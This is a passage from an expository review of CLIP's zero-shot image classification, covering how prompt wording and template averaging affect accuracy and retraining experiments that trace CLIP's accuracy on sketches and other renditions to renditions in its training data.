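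CLIP has only a class's name to identify it by, whereas a classifier trained on labelled pictures learns each class from examples and doesn't need good names. Radford and colleagues found that dataset creators had mostly treated names as an afterthought. Most datasets label images with a number and keep the English names in a separate file, and two datasets, of flowers and of German traffic signs, seemed to have no such file.

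ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. The same prompt gives both classes the same weights, so every picture scores equally on the two, and no improvement to the image encoder can break the tie. If the software always picks the first "crane", it gets every picture of the second one wrong. That would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, since each class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so a complete failure on one class can be easy to miss.

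In a dataset of pet breeds, "boxer" means the dog, but the text encoder processes each prompt separately, so "A photo of a boxer." could equally describe an athlete. Radford and colleagues got better results with "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet."

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, generated this kind of hint automatically. They gave the class names to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, asked what the classes had in common, and put the answer in the prompt, as in "A photo of a breed: a boxer." With ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's smaller encoders, accuracy on pets rose from 85.1% to 86.7%. On satellite images, whose labels include vague words such as "Industrial" and "Residential", it rose from 40.8% to 48.9%.

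Roth and colleagues also tried the hints on the wrong datasets. Calling pets a "place" lowered accuracy to 79.9%, as expected if the hint works through its meaning. But calling satellite images "food" gave 47.8% accuracy, almost as high as the correct hint, "land use". Most of the gain on satellite images therefore can't come from resolving an ambiguity, and they don't explain such cases.

### Averaging over many templates

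Radford and colleagues report that the prompt "A photo of a {label}." improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name. Averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, the two changes together raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average, about as much as using an encoder with four times the computation.

The averaging takes place before CLIP sees any picture. For class $k$, the text encoder embeds the class name in each of $T$ templates, which gives the vectors $w_{k,1}, \dots, w_{k,T}$, all of length 1. Their mean is a shorter vector of length $r_k$, and dividing by $r_k$ restores length 1. The cosine between a picture $x$ and the resulting class vector $\bar w_k$ is

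$$x\cdot\bar w_k = \frac{1}{r_k}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x\cdot w_{k,t}$$

If $r_k$ is about the same for every class, this ranks the classes by their average cosine over all templates. For ImageNet, the text encoder has to embed 80,000 sentences once, but afterwards only 1,000 vectors remain, so classifying a picture takes no more computation than with a single template.

Suppose CLIP has to label a picture of a dog tattoo as "cat" or "dog" (the cosine similarities here are invented). With the template "A photo of a {label}.", "cat" scores 0.22 and "dog" 0.21, so CLIP wrongly picks "cat". With "A tattoo of a {label}.", "dog" scores 0.30 and "cat" 0.27. Averaging the scores from both templates gives 0.255 for "dog" and 0.245 for "cat", so CLIP correctly picks "dog".

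*What does a platypus look like?* (2023) measured a smaller gain from the standard templates, from 73.5% with "a photo of a {}" to 75.5% with the full set. The paper lists all 80 ImageNet templates, of which 43 contain the word "photo", often with a flaw or quality, as in "a blurry photo of a {}." Three more begin with "itap", internet shorthand for "I took a picture". The other 34 name 17 kinds of rendition or material, each once with "a" and once with "the": art, cartoon, doodle, drawing, embroidery, graffiti, origami, painting, plastic, plushie, rendering, rendition, sculpture, sketch, tattoo, toy and video game.

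Many of these are also among the style words that Hendrycks and colleagues used to search for ImageNet-R's pictures. According to OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification*, one notebook holds the prompts for ImageNet and for the shifted test sets in the 2021 comparison. CLIP therefore very probably scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R with class weights built from prompts that mention tattoos and origami. The result is still valid because the templates contain no labelled images, but someone who uses only "A photo of a {label}." should expect a lower score.

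### Descriptions and random words

Class names leave out most of what people know about how an object looks. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 list features useful for recognising each class in a photo. They combined each feature with the class name, in the form "{class}, which has {feature}", and scored a class by its average similarity to these phrases. A photo of a hen, for example, should match phrases about a beak and feathers. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 3.2 to 4.5 points, depending on the encoder, and users could see which features had matched.

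GPT-3 gave some classes useless features, such as the smell of a jackfruit. For "Vespa", the scooter, it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. CLIP could also misread a correct description. The phrase "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched stock photos of jaguars especially well, most of all those with "stock" printed on them.

Menon and Vondrick measured these gains against bare class names, and most of the advantage disappears when the baseline is an ordinary prompt. Roth and colleagues found that adding descriptions to the prompt "A photo of a {label}." raised ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 63.1%. For OpenAI's best model, Menon and Vondrick report 76.2% with descriptions, the same accuracy Radford and colleagues got with their templates.

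Roth and colleagues replaced GPT-3's class descriptions with nonsense. Their method, WaffleCLIP, appends random words such as "foot loud", or random characters, to the usual prompt and averages over 30 variants per class. Over eight datasets, ViT-B/32 had an average accuracy of 57.3% with the plain prompt, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. With the two other encoders they tested, the descriptions beat the random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

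The content of descriptions affects CLIP's answers, although on average correct descriptions help hardly more than random text. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes, average accuracy fell to 55.0%, below that of the plain prompt. Descriptions also changed more individual predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text gave higher accuracy.

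Much of the accuracy gain seems to come from averaging over descriptions. Scoring each class by its single best-matching description, which should help if the details matter, lowered accuracy to slightly below that of the plain prompt. Adding random noise directly to the class embeddings didn't help either, probably because the noise mostly averages out and leaves the original vector. Extra words, even meaningless ones, pass through the text encoder with the class name and can shift the average.

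Using text about an object as the prompt can lower accuracy. *What does a platypus look like?* reports 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet with dictionary definitions as prompts, no better than "a photo of a {}", and 68.2% with the first sentences of Wikipedia articles. Full sentences from GPT-3 describing how each class looks reached 76.7%, about a point above the standard templates, and accuracy on some classes rose by around 40 points.

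### Prompts with "photo" for pictures that aren't photographs

"A photo of a dog." is a false description of a pencil sketch, so one might expect the word "photo" to cause errors. In the simplest case it makes no difference. Suppose the word adds the same vector $m$ to the embedding of every class, and write $c_{\text{dog}}$ and $c_{\text{cat}}$ for the parts that depend on the class. The comparison between "dog" and "cat" is then

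$$x\cdot\big[(c_{\text{dog}}+m)-(c_{\text{cat}}+m)\big] = x\cdot(c_{\text{dog}}-c_{\text{cat}})$$

and $m$ cancels. The sketch matches both sentences less well, but by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. A medium word can change the answer only if it affects some classes more than others. That probably happens to some extent, because a text encoder doesn't simply add up words. "A photo of a strawberry." might emphasise red colour more than "A sketch of a strawberry." does, for instance.

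The table compares several kinds of wording for ViT-B/32. Menon and Vondrick measured the result in the first row, and Roth and colleagues measured the next three. The last two come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

| Wording | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name | 58.5% | – | – |
| "A photo of a {label}." | 62.0% | 66.0% | 40.7% |
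| GPT-3's descriptions | 63.1% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| Random words and characters | 63.3% | 67.3% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI's 80 templates | 63.4% | 69.3% | 42.4% |
| Prompts found by automatic search | 65.2% | 68.1% | 42.2% |

Comparisons between rows from different teams are rough because the teams may have used slightly different class names. Roth and colleagues also don't name the encoder beside their results on renditions, but of the three encoders they tested, only ViT-B/32 fits the scores.

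Random text adds 1.3 points on each of the three test sets, which is roughly the gain from averaging without any mention of style. OpenAI's templates add 1.4 points on ImageNet, 3.3 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch, so naming the styles seems to add about 2 points on ImageNet-R and less than half a point on ImageNet-Sketch. Only 6 of the 80 templates mention a sketch, drawing or doodle, so they have little influence on the average. A cleaner test of matching the prompt to the image style would compare "A sketch of a {label}." alone with "A photo of a {label}." alone on ImageNet-Sketch.

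GPT-3's descriptions raised accuracy on photographs but lowered it by 0.9 points on ImageNet-R. Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 for features useful "in a photo", and a plush toy or a tattoo may lack the colours and textures GPT-3 listed. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on black-and-white sketches rose slightly.

Wang, Jia and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose the prompt's words, at each step replacing one word piece with the one that most reduced the classification loss. ImageNet accuracy rose for all six CLIP encoders they tested, by up to 2.6 points, while accuracy on ImageNet-R fell for all six, by up to 1.3. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch changed little for most of them. The linear probe fitted to ImageNet also gained accuracy on photographs and lost it on renditions. Tuning the wording to one kind of picture apparently carries the same risk as tuning the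 weights to it, on a smaller scale.

These wording effects are all small compared with CLIP's lead on renditions. In tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues, a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet scored 44.7% on ImageNet-R and 32.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, although it beat CLIP by 15 points on ordinary photographs. Even with the worst wording in the table, CLIP is 20 points ahead on ImageNet-R and 8 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers conclude that the image encoder matters most and that optimising prompts has limited impact.

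### Object or medium

The medium matters much more when it is one of the candidate labels. In an example from the documentation for OpenAI's *CLIP* code, ViT-B/32 classifies the overview diagram of CLIP's method, which includes a small picture of a dog. It gives "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. The image's cosine similarity to "a diagram" is about 0.055 higher than to "a dog", but its similarity to "a dog" is only 0.003 higher than to "a cat". Without "a diagram" on the list, the dog would get 58% and the cat 42%.

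A stone lion outside a library could raise the same problem. The cosines below are invented, and the scale is again 100.

| Prompt | Cosine | Probability | Probability without "statue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a statue. | 0.29 | 95% | – |
| A photo of a lion. | 0.26 | 5% | 98% |
| A photo of a tiger. | 0.22 | 0.1% | 2% |
| A photo of a fountain. | 0.20 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

If CLIP labels a picture of a lion statue "tiger", it is wrong on any reading of the labels. "Statue" is true of the picture, and is an error only if the person who wrote the list wanted to know which animal the statue depicts. Removing "statue" from the list and classifying the picture again helps to show whether CLIP can identify the animal. If it then chooses "lion", the image embedding distinguished the lion from the remaining candidates.

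Almost all of ImageNet's classes are objects and animals rather than kinds of rendition, so confusion between the two can explain only a few of CLIP's errors on the standard rendition sets. Exceptions include "teddy bear" and "comic book", and a plush polar bear could reasonably match "teddy bear". The problem is likely to be more common in practice, where people write their own class lists and may well include "toy", "poster" and "dog" in the same one.

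### Finer label sets

Some labels are unclear because they are too broad. One class in the dataset CIFAR20 is called "large man-made outdoor things" and includes bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. Few captions would contain that phrase. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, classify such pictures by way of narrower names:

1. List subclasses for each class, such as "castle" and "bridge".
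2. Compute CLIP's probabilities over all the subclasses together.
3. Multiply each by the probability of its parent class, which CLIP computes separately from the original labels.
4. Pick the subclass with the largest product and return its parent.

Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a castle 60% for "castle" and 10% for "mountain", but only 20% for the original label "large man-made outdoor things" and 60% for "large natural outdoor scenes". Using the original labels alone would give the wrong answer. CHiLS multiplies the probability of each specific class by that of its original label, which gives 0.12 for "castle" and 0.06 for "mountain", so it correctly returns "large man-made outdoor things".

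The gain from using subclasses depends heavily on where they come from. With the dataset's own finer labels, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 85.3% on CIFAR20 and from 53.1% to 85.3% on a version of ObjectNet with broad labels. With subclasses generated by GPT-3, the gains were 5.4 and 0.4 points, and they stayed below 2.5 points on every dataset except CIFAR20. Using the true subclasses requires knowing which kinds of object the dataset contains, and a user with unlabelled pictures may not know this.

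CHiLS helps less as the original labels become more specific. Novack and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, whose classes form a hierarchy. At the broadest level, CHiLS raised accuracy from 67.4% to 97.1%. At the sixth level, where nearly all classes are already specific, it raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.1%. CHiLS therefore improves accuracy only slightly with the usual ImageNet labels.

A classifier could treat renditions the same way, by listing "lion statue", "toy lion" and "lion cartoon" as subclasses of "lion". A photo of a stone lion that matches "lion statue" would then count as a lion. Novack and colleagues used narrower kinds of object as subclasses, so their results don't show how well subclasses based on medium would work.

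### What wording reveals about the image encoder

Changing the wording doesn't change the image embedding, so if new wording corrects an answer, the embedding must already have contained enough information to separate the classes. The 32-point gain on ObjectNet is strong evidence that it did. Someone who tested only the broad labels might have blamed the image encoder for failures caused by the class names.

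If rewording a prompt doesn't help, the image embedding may still contain the information needed to classify the image. Another sentence might have worked, and a linear probe can use weights that no sentence produces. An improvement also doesn't show which visual features CLIP used. For example, "tiger, which has stripes" may improve the result without CLIP using the stripes, because random words can bring a similar gain. To show that a description works through its meaning, a researcher should at least compare it with meaningless text of similar length.

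Wording also gives only limited control over which kind of label CLIP picks. In *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022) collected photographs with two correct labels of different kinds, such as an object and an action, or an object and a word printed in the scene. When the choice was between an object and a printed word, CLIP picked each about half the time, but it strongly favored one of them for most individual photographs. The preference was hard to predict, and CLIP sometimes picked a small piece of text over a large object, or a minor object over an obvious action.

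Menon and colleagues then added phrases to the candidate labels to specify the kind of answer they wanted. When CLIP chose between objects and actions, asking for actions made it choose them 29.6% more often, but asking for objects made it choose objects 37.5% less often. This may be partly because a phrase shared by all candidates largely cancels out, as the word "photo" does. They argue that the image encoder determines the task before any label is considered. That claim is slightly too strong, because a preference between two labels always depends on both text embeddings as well as the image.

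Changing the picture worked better than rewording the labels. Researchers kept CLIP's weights frozen and trained two borders of pixels to put around every photograph, one to make CLIP choose the object and the other to make it choose the printed word. On new photographs, CLIP chose the object 97.7% of the time with the first border and the printed word 95.2% of the time with the second. The frozen encoder could therefore produce an embedding that favoured either answer, even where rewording the labels had failed to change CLIP's choice.

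## Retraining experiments on where the accuracy on renditions comes from

Radford and colleagues suspected several causes of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, but fitting CLIP's class weights to ImageNet did not show which of them mattered. When they discussed why the fitting had helped only with photographs like ImageNet's, they wrote, "We do not have confident answers to these questions at this time." Other researchers then trained CLIP-type models on public images so that they could change one factor and keep the others fixed.

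Four explanations were open:

- Captions may teach the encoder something that class labels don't. The word "dog" accompanies photographs, cartoons and statues of dogs, which could lead the encoder to represent them alike.
- The contrastive loss may produce features that survive a change of style.
- CLIP had no tuning to ImageNet, so it could not pick up regularities that hold only in ImageNet's photographs.
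- CLIP's training data may have contained so many sketches and cartoons that a test sketch was an ordinary image for it.

If one of the first three is enough by itself, a CLIP model trained only on captioned photographs from the web should classify drawings well. If the fourth is right, such a model should do about as badly on drawings as an ImageNet classifier.

### Captions and labels on the same photographs

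Isolating the effect of captions requires images with both captions and class labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions. It pairs 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr with their original titles, descriptions and tags. This text includes the class name in 94% of cases.

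They then trained one ResNet-50 on these photographs and their captions with CLIP's contrastive loss, and another on the same photographs and their class labels, as in standard ImageNet training. The table also includes models trained with labels on only part of the data, because their ImageNet accuracy is about the same as that of the model trained with captions.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
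|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Template sentences as captions, all images | 50.5% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

Training on captions gave no advantage on renditions. Interpolating between the second and third rows gives about 12% on ImageNet-R and 4% on ImageNet-Sketch for a label-trained model with 31.5% on ImageNet. Both figures are slightly higher than the caption-trained model's. On ObjectNet, the caption-trained model was about 2 points ahead. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model follow roughly the same trend, and that neither comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

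To test whether half a million captions were too few to learn from, the researchers froze OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, and trained a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions to match it. Accuracy rose to 38.3% on ImageNet and 15.5% on ImageNet-R. A label-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 15% on ImageNet-R, so the better text encoder improved overall accuracy but not robustness.

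This experiment is a weak test of whether captions improve accuracy on renditions. Nearly all the images in ImageNet-Captions are photographs, so the training data included almost no drawings of dogs that the word "dog" could link to photographs of dogs. If captions help by linking different depictions of the same thing, they had little opportunity to do so here. The scores on sketches are also so low that a modest advantage would be hard to see.

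A second experiment used a collection on which CLIP training does produce robustness, the 14.8 million captioned Flickr images of YFCC-15M. Fang and colleagues built a competitor that uses as little language as possible:

1. Train an image encoder on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns to match two altered copies of the same picture.
2. Search the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes, and keep the images that match exactly one class. This left 1.7 million images, 11% of the collection.
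3. Discard the text and train an ordinary classifier on the resulting labels, starting from the SimCLR encoder.

This classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on all the captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two therefore have similar effective robustness, though the classifier had no text encoder and used only the class names in the captions. It also had a fixed list of classes and no prompts, so it is hard to attribute the robustness to zero-shot classification.

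SimCLR is itself contrastive, so this comparison can't rule out the contrastive loss as the source of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tested the loss separately with SimCLR's successor and two related methods, all trained on ImageNet's pictures, and found little or no effective robustness. The caption-trained models in the table also suggest that the loss isn't the source, since they used CLIP's own loss.

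Prompts did not explain the effective robustness either. Across more than a hundred variations of template and class name, effective robustness sometimes rose, but only when accuracy fell substantially. Mixing a good classifier's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guesses are equally inaccurate on every test set. The number of training images is also an unlikely cause, because earlier work showed that discarding training images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

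By elimination, Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the *training distribution*, the mix of images in its training set. They think language helps indirectly, by letting people collect varied images from the web without labeling them. But the term covers every property of the images, from the range of objects and camera angles to the number of cartoons, and their experiments don't show which properties help.

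### Removing training images that resemble the test images

A web collection may simply contain near copies of the test sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's own training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%.

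Resemblance here is the cosine similarity between two image embeddings from an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 69% of test sketches correctly when the training data contained a duplicate, and 35% when the closest training image was only distantly similar. This suggests that similar training images improve accuracy, but the correlation could have another cause. A conventional drawing of a common object has many look-alikes on the web and is probably also easier to recognise.

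To test for a causal effect, the researchers removed the look-alikes and trained CLIP again. They started with LAION-200M, a version of the collection without internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training photographs with captions of the form "a photo of a {object class}". Writing $s$ for the similarity, they then deleted a LAION image $x$ if, for any test sketch $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

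where $z$ ranges over ImageNet's training photographs. Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a banana has a similarity of 0.6 to it. A web drawing of a banana with a similarity of 0.8 has to go, while one with 0.55 can stay. After this step, no test sketch has a closer match in the web collection than it has in ImageNet.

For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. When the researchers applied the rule to six test sets at once, accuracy was 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R. For each of the four test sets of photographs, the rule removed fewer than 400,000 images, and accuracy hardly changed.

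An ImageNet classifier as good on photographs as the retrained CLIP would get roughly 14% of the sketches right. Removing the close matches cut CLIP's lead over a comparable ImageNet classifier from about 36 points to about 31, so they account for only a small part of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the scale and diversity of CLIP's data let it learn features that generalise better.

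That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The rule removes only the images closest to the test sketches. It would usually keep a drawing of an object missing from ImageNet, or a drawing of a banana in a very different style. The researchers say they don't claim to have tested CLIP on a style it has never seen. That would have required a reliable way to identify every rendition in the collection, and they doubted that anyone could define the category precisely enough.

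Adding the ImageNet photographs also provided some evidence on the third explanation. It raised accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 68.7%, and slightly raised accuracy on sketches and on ImageNet-R. Evidently, training on ImageNet doesn't reduce accuracy on renditions when its photographs are a small part of a broad collection.

### Training on photographs alone

A year later, a largely overlapping team built the missing filter. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used it to sort LAION-200M into photographs, renditions and ambiguous images.

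The researchers used texture to classify images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images, such as photographs and realistic computer graphics, preserve fine texture. Renditions, which include most sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified textures. The ambiguous group includes images that are mostly text, tattoos with much of the hand or back visible, and sculptures surrounded by real objects. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

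The team used 13,000 of these labels to train two classifiers, both based on an existing CLIP model, one to detect photographs and one to detect renditions. They made the classifiers strict enough that 98% of the images each accepted from a validation set belonged to its category. As a result, the classifiers missed more than half of the true photographs and renditions. They accepted 57 million of the nearly 200 million images as photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million as renditions (LAION-Rendition). The team left the other 64% out of both sets.

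The 16 million figure is a lower bound, and looser thresholds give about 28 million renditions. The same classifiers found 5,000 to 15,000 renditions in ImageNet's training set, or 0.4% to 1.2% of its images. A CLIP model trained on LAION therefore has at least a thousand times as many renditions in its training data as an ImageNet classifier.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained a ViT-B/32 on each of several sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. The team had first cleaned the test sets with their classifiers, because the rendition sets contained some photographs and the photograph sets contained some renditions.

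| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of the photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million of the photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, while its accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. Putting back only clear renditions restored the accuracy completely (second row), so the drop was not caused by the absence of the ambiguous images, which the filter had also discarded.

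LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions, because even a 1% error rate would let through 570,000 images. If the remaining renditions helped at all, a perfect filter would have produced a larger drop in accuracy.

The photographs-only model learned from captions with the contrastive loss and was not tuned to ImageNet, so it had all the features named in the first three explanations. According to the team, its performance on renditions still fell to a level similar to that of ImageNet-trained models. The three explanations, even together, are therefore not enough to explain CLIP's accuracy on renditions.

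The same model kept CLIP's effective robustness on unusual photographs, averaged over ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. CLIP's large leads on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R therefore have at least partly different sources. Training on a broad collection of photographs is enough for the lead on ObjectNet, but the lead on ImageNet-R also requires renditions in the training data.

This result seems to contradict the 2023 experiment, in which CLIP lost only about 5 points on sketches, but the two teams removed different images. After the earlier team removed the matches to all six test sets, its training set had 187 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their classifiers to this set and found that at least 6.4% of the images were renditions, compared with 7.9% before the removal. By that count, about three quarters of the clear renditions remained. Together, the experiments show that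 CLIP can recognise a sketch without having trained on a close match for it, but does much worse if it hasn't trained on any renditions.

Photographs contribute some of the accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on photographs still classified about 18% of renditions correctly, on average, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. Some features learned from photographs apparently carry over to renditions once the training data includes some drawings.

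### Drawings of classes seen only in photographs

The two filtering studies do not establish how CLIP uses the renditions in its training data. It may need drawings of each class, learning what a drawn dog looks like from drawings of dogs. Or it may learn how drawing works in general from drawings of some things and apply this to others. The table shows the simplest case of the second possibility.

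| | Photographs | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | In training | In training |
| Cats | In training | Only in the test |

If a model trained on the first three groups recognises the drawn cats, it has combined a class and a style that it saw in training, but never together. Researchers call this *compositional generalisation*. They can't test it on web collections because nobody knows which styles each class appears in.

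In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which renditions were in the training data. They combined captioned images, mostly photographs, with DomainNet, a labelled collection that shows the same classes as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles called Quickdraw. DomainNet has no captions, so they wrote them from templates. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on the same held-out classes in the same style. The results below are for sketches, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder.

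| Training images in addition to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the held-out classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not on the answer list | 27.1% |
| The four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% |
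| The four other styles, and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

A model trained on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles, but no sketches, was about 11 points more accurate on sketches than one trained on photographs. When the researchers added the styles one by one, some improved accuracy much more than others and a few slightly lowered it, so the benefit depends on how closely an added style resembles the tested one.

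Sketches of other classes gave no benefit at first. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a limited set of classes, a model can learn that anything sketched belongs to that set. In the example with cats and dogs, it would label a drawn cat as a dog because all the drawings in its training data show dogs. To check this, they replaced the sketches with images from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out every class that overlaps with DomainNet. The sketched classes were then no longer among the possible answers, so the shortcut could not lead the model to a wrong one, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The new sketches also came from a different source and showed different objects, which may account for some of the gain.

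The best model trained without sketches of the held-out classes reached 36.9% accuracy, which closed 70% of the gap between the photographs-only model and the model trained on such sketches. CLIP can therefore transfer much of what it learns about a style to new classes, but drawings of the class itself still help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same ability explains the result of the 2023 removal experiment, in which close matches to the test sketches were removed from CLIP's training data but many other renditions remained. This explanation is plausible, though they add that other factors could be involved.

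Quickdraw was an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes and 1.7% from the others, even though its training data included the other styles. The researchers first suspected that captions naming the style encouraged the encoder to keep doodles apart from other images. When they removed the style from all captions, the embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the classes without training doodles fell to 0.7%.

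They then compared which neurons mattered most for recognising a class in each style, and found less overlap between Quickdraw and the other styles (a similarity score of 0.218) than among the other styles (0.268). They infer that the model processes doodles by a partly separate route, which works for classes whose doodles were in the training data and fails for the rest. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is only correlational, because they did not force the network to share more of its processing across styles and check whether accuracy improved.

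### The remaining case for captions and the loss

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles. The classifiers improved as the variety of styles increased, as CLIP did, but CLIP was consistently better. This is the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found on ImageNet-Captions. One possible reason is that the new experiment included renditions, which the captions could connect with photographs, and the older one did not. But the new comparison is less tightly controlled. The classifiers had to learn a combined list of ImageNet's and DomainNet's classes, which differs from CLIP's task in more than the use of captions.

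Kempf and colleagues suggest that the richness of the captions could explain CLIP's advantage, and cite a theoretical argument to support this. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) offer a mathematical proof that a model trained on images and text with a contrastive loss gets its robustness from more than varied images. They conclude that the loss and the richness of the captions are also crucial.

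Rich captions might help a model distinguish an object from its usual background. Suppose nearly all training photographs of cows also show grass. For a model that learns only from the label "cow", grass is almost as good a clue as the animal. Captions such as "a brown cow with horns on the grass" include a word for the grass, and the same word appears in captions of football pitches and picnics. Training on such captions therefore favours an encoder that represents grass separately from cows. That encoder could then recognise a cow by its horns in a line drawing that has no grass or colour.

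This argument doesn't necessarily conflict with the proof by Wang and colleagues that contrastive training can make a model associate a background with a caption. Each proof holds only under its assumptions about the data, and a background that almost always appears with the same caption is a different case from one that captions describe separately. We can't tell from either proof how much captions contribute in a model trained on real web data, where many captions are short or barely describe the picture.

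The experiments suggest that captions contribute little to accuracy on renditions compared with the images. Adding renditions to LAION-Natural more than doubled this accuracy, while the type of caption and the loss stayed the same. Rich captions may still help a model learn more from the renditions in its training data. Measuring this would require training on the same pictures, in many styles, once with full captions and once with bare class names.

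### From small models to OpenAI's CLIP

All of these models are smaller than OpenAI's best one, and most were trained on far fewer images. Fang and colleagues used up to 15 million images, Kempf and colleagues used roughly 0.5 to 10 million, and the photographs-only experiment used 57 million, compared with OpenAI's 400 million. These experiments would not reveal a property that appears only at larger scale.

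There is fairly good evidence that the main result doesn't depend on scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated their comparison at five training set sizes between 4 and 57 million images. At each size, on most of the cleaned rendition sets, the photographs-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random selection of images. If more photographs could replace drawings, this ratio should have risen as the training sets grew. Going from 57 to 400 million images is a sevenfold increase, half the roughly fourteenfold increase they had already covered. As for the encoder, Fang and colleagues note that OpenAI's CLIP models of different sizes and designs showed the same robustness trend.

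A comparison of two full-scale models also suggests that the collection of training images matters. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and one trained on LAION-400M had the same encoder design, about the same number of training images and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, 63.4% and 62.9%. The LAION model scored higher on ImageNet-Sketch, with 49.4% against 42.3%, and on ImageNet-R, with 73.5% against 69.2%. OpenAI's model was ahead by almost 10 points on ImageNet-A, so neither model is more robust on all three datasets. The training runs may have differed in other details, but the collections are the most obvious difference.

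The direction of the effect generalizes better than the exact figures. Kempf and colleagues had to use a few hundred thousand images in five styles, because no large collection has labels for both class and style. With millions of drawings of thousands of objects, the shortcut they found would probably be much weaker, since hardly any class would be missing from the drawings. Without labels for both class and style, nobody can say how often OpenAI's CLIP has to combine a class and a style that never appeared together in its training set. If that set had the same share of renditions as LAION, it would contain between 32 and 55 million of them, and few ImageNet classes would lack drawings.

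OpenAI's CLIP therefore very likely gets most of its lead on renditions from renditions in its training data, assuming that OpenAI's unreleased dataset resembles LAION in this respect. Kempf and colleagues propose sorting LAION by individual styles and repeating their experiment on it to find out how much of the lead comes from transfer between classes, but they lacked the computing power to do so.

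## Multimodal neurons and what they explain

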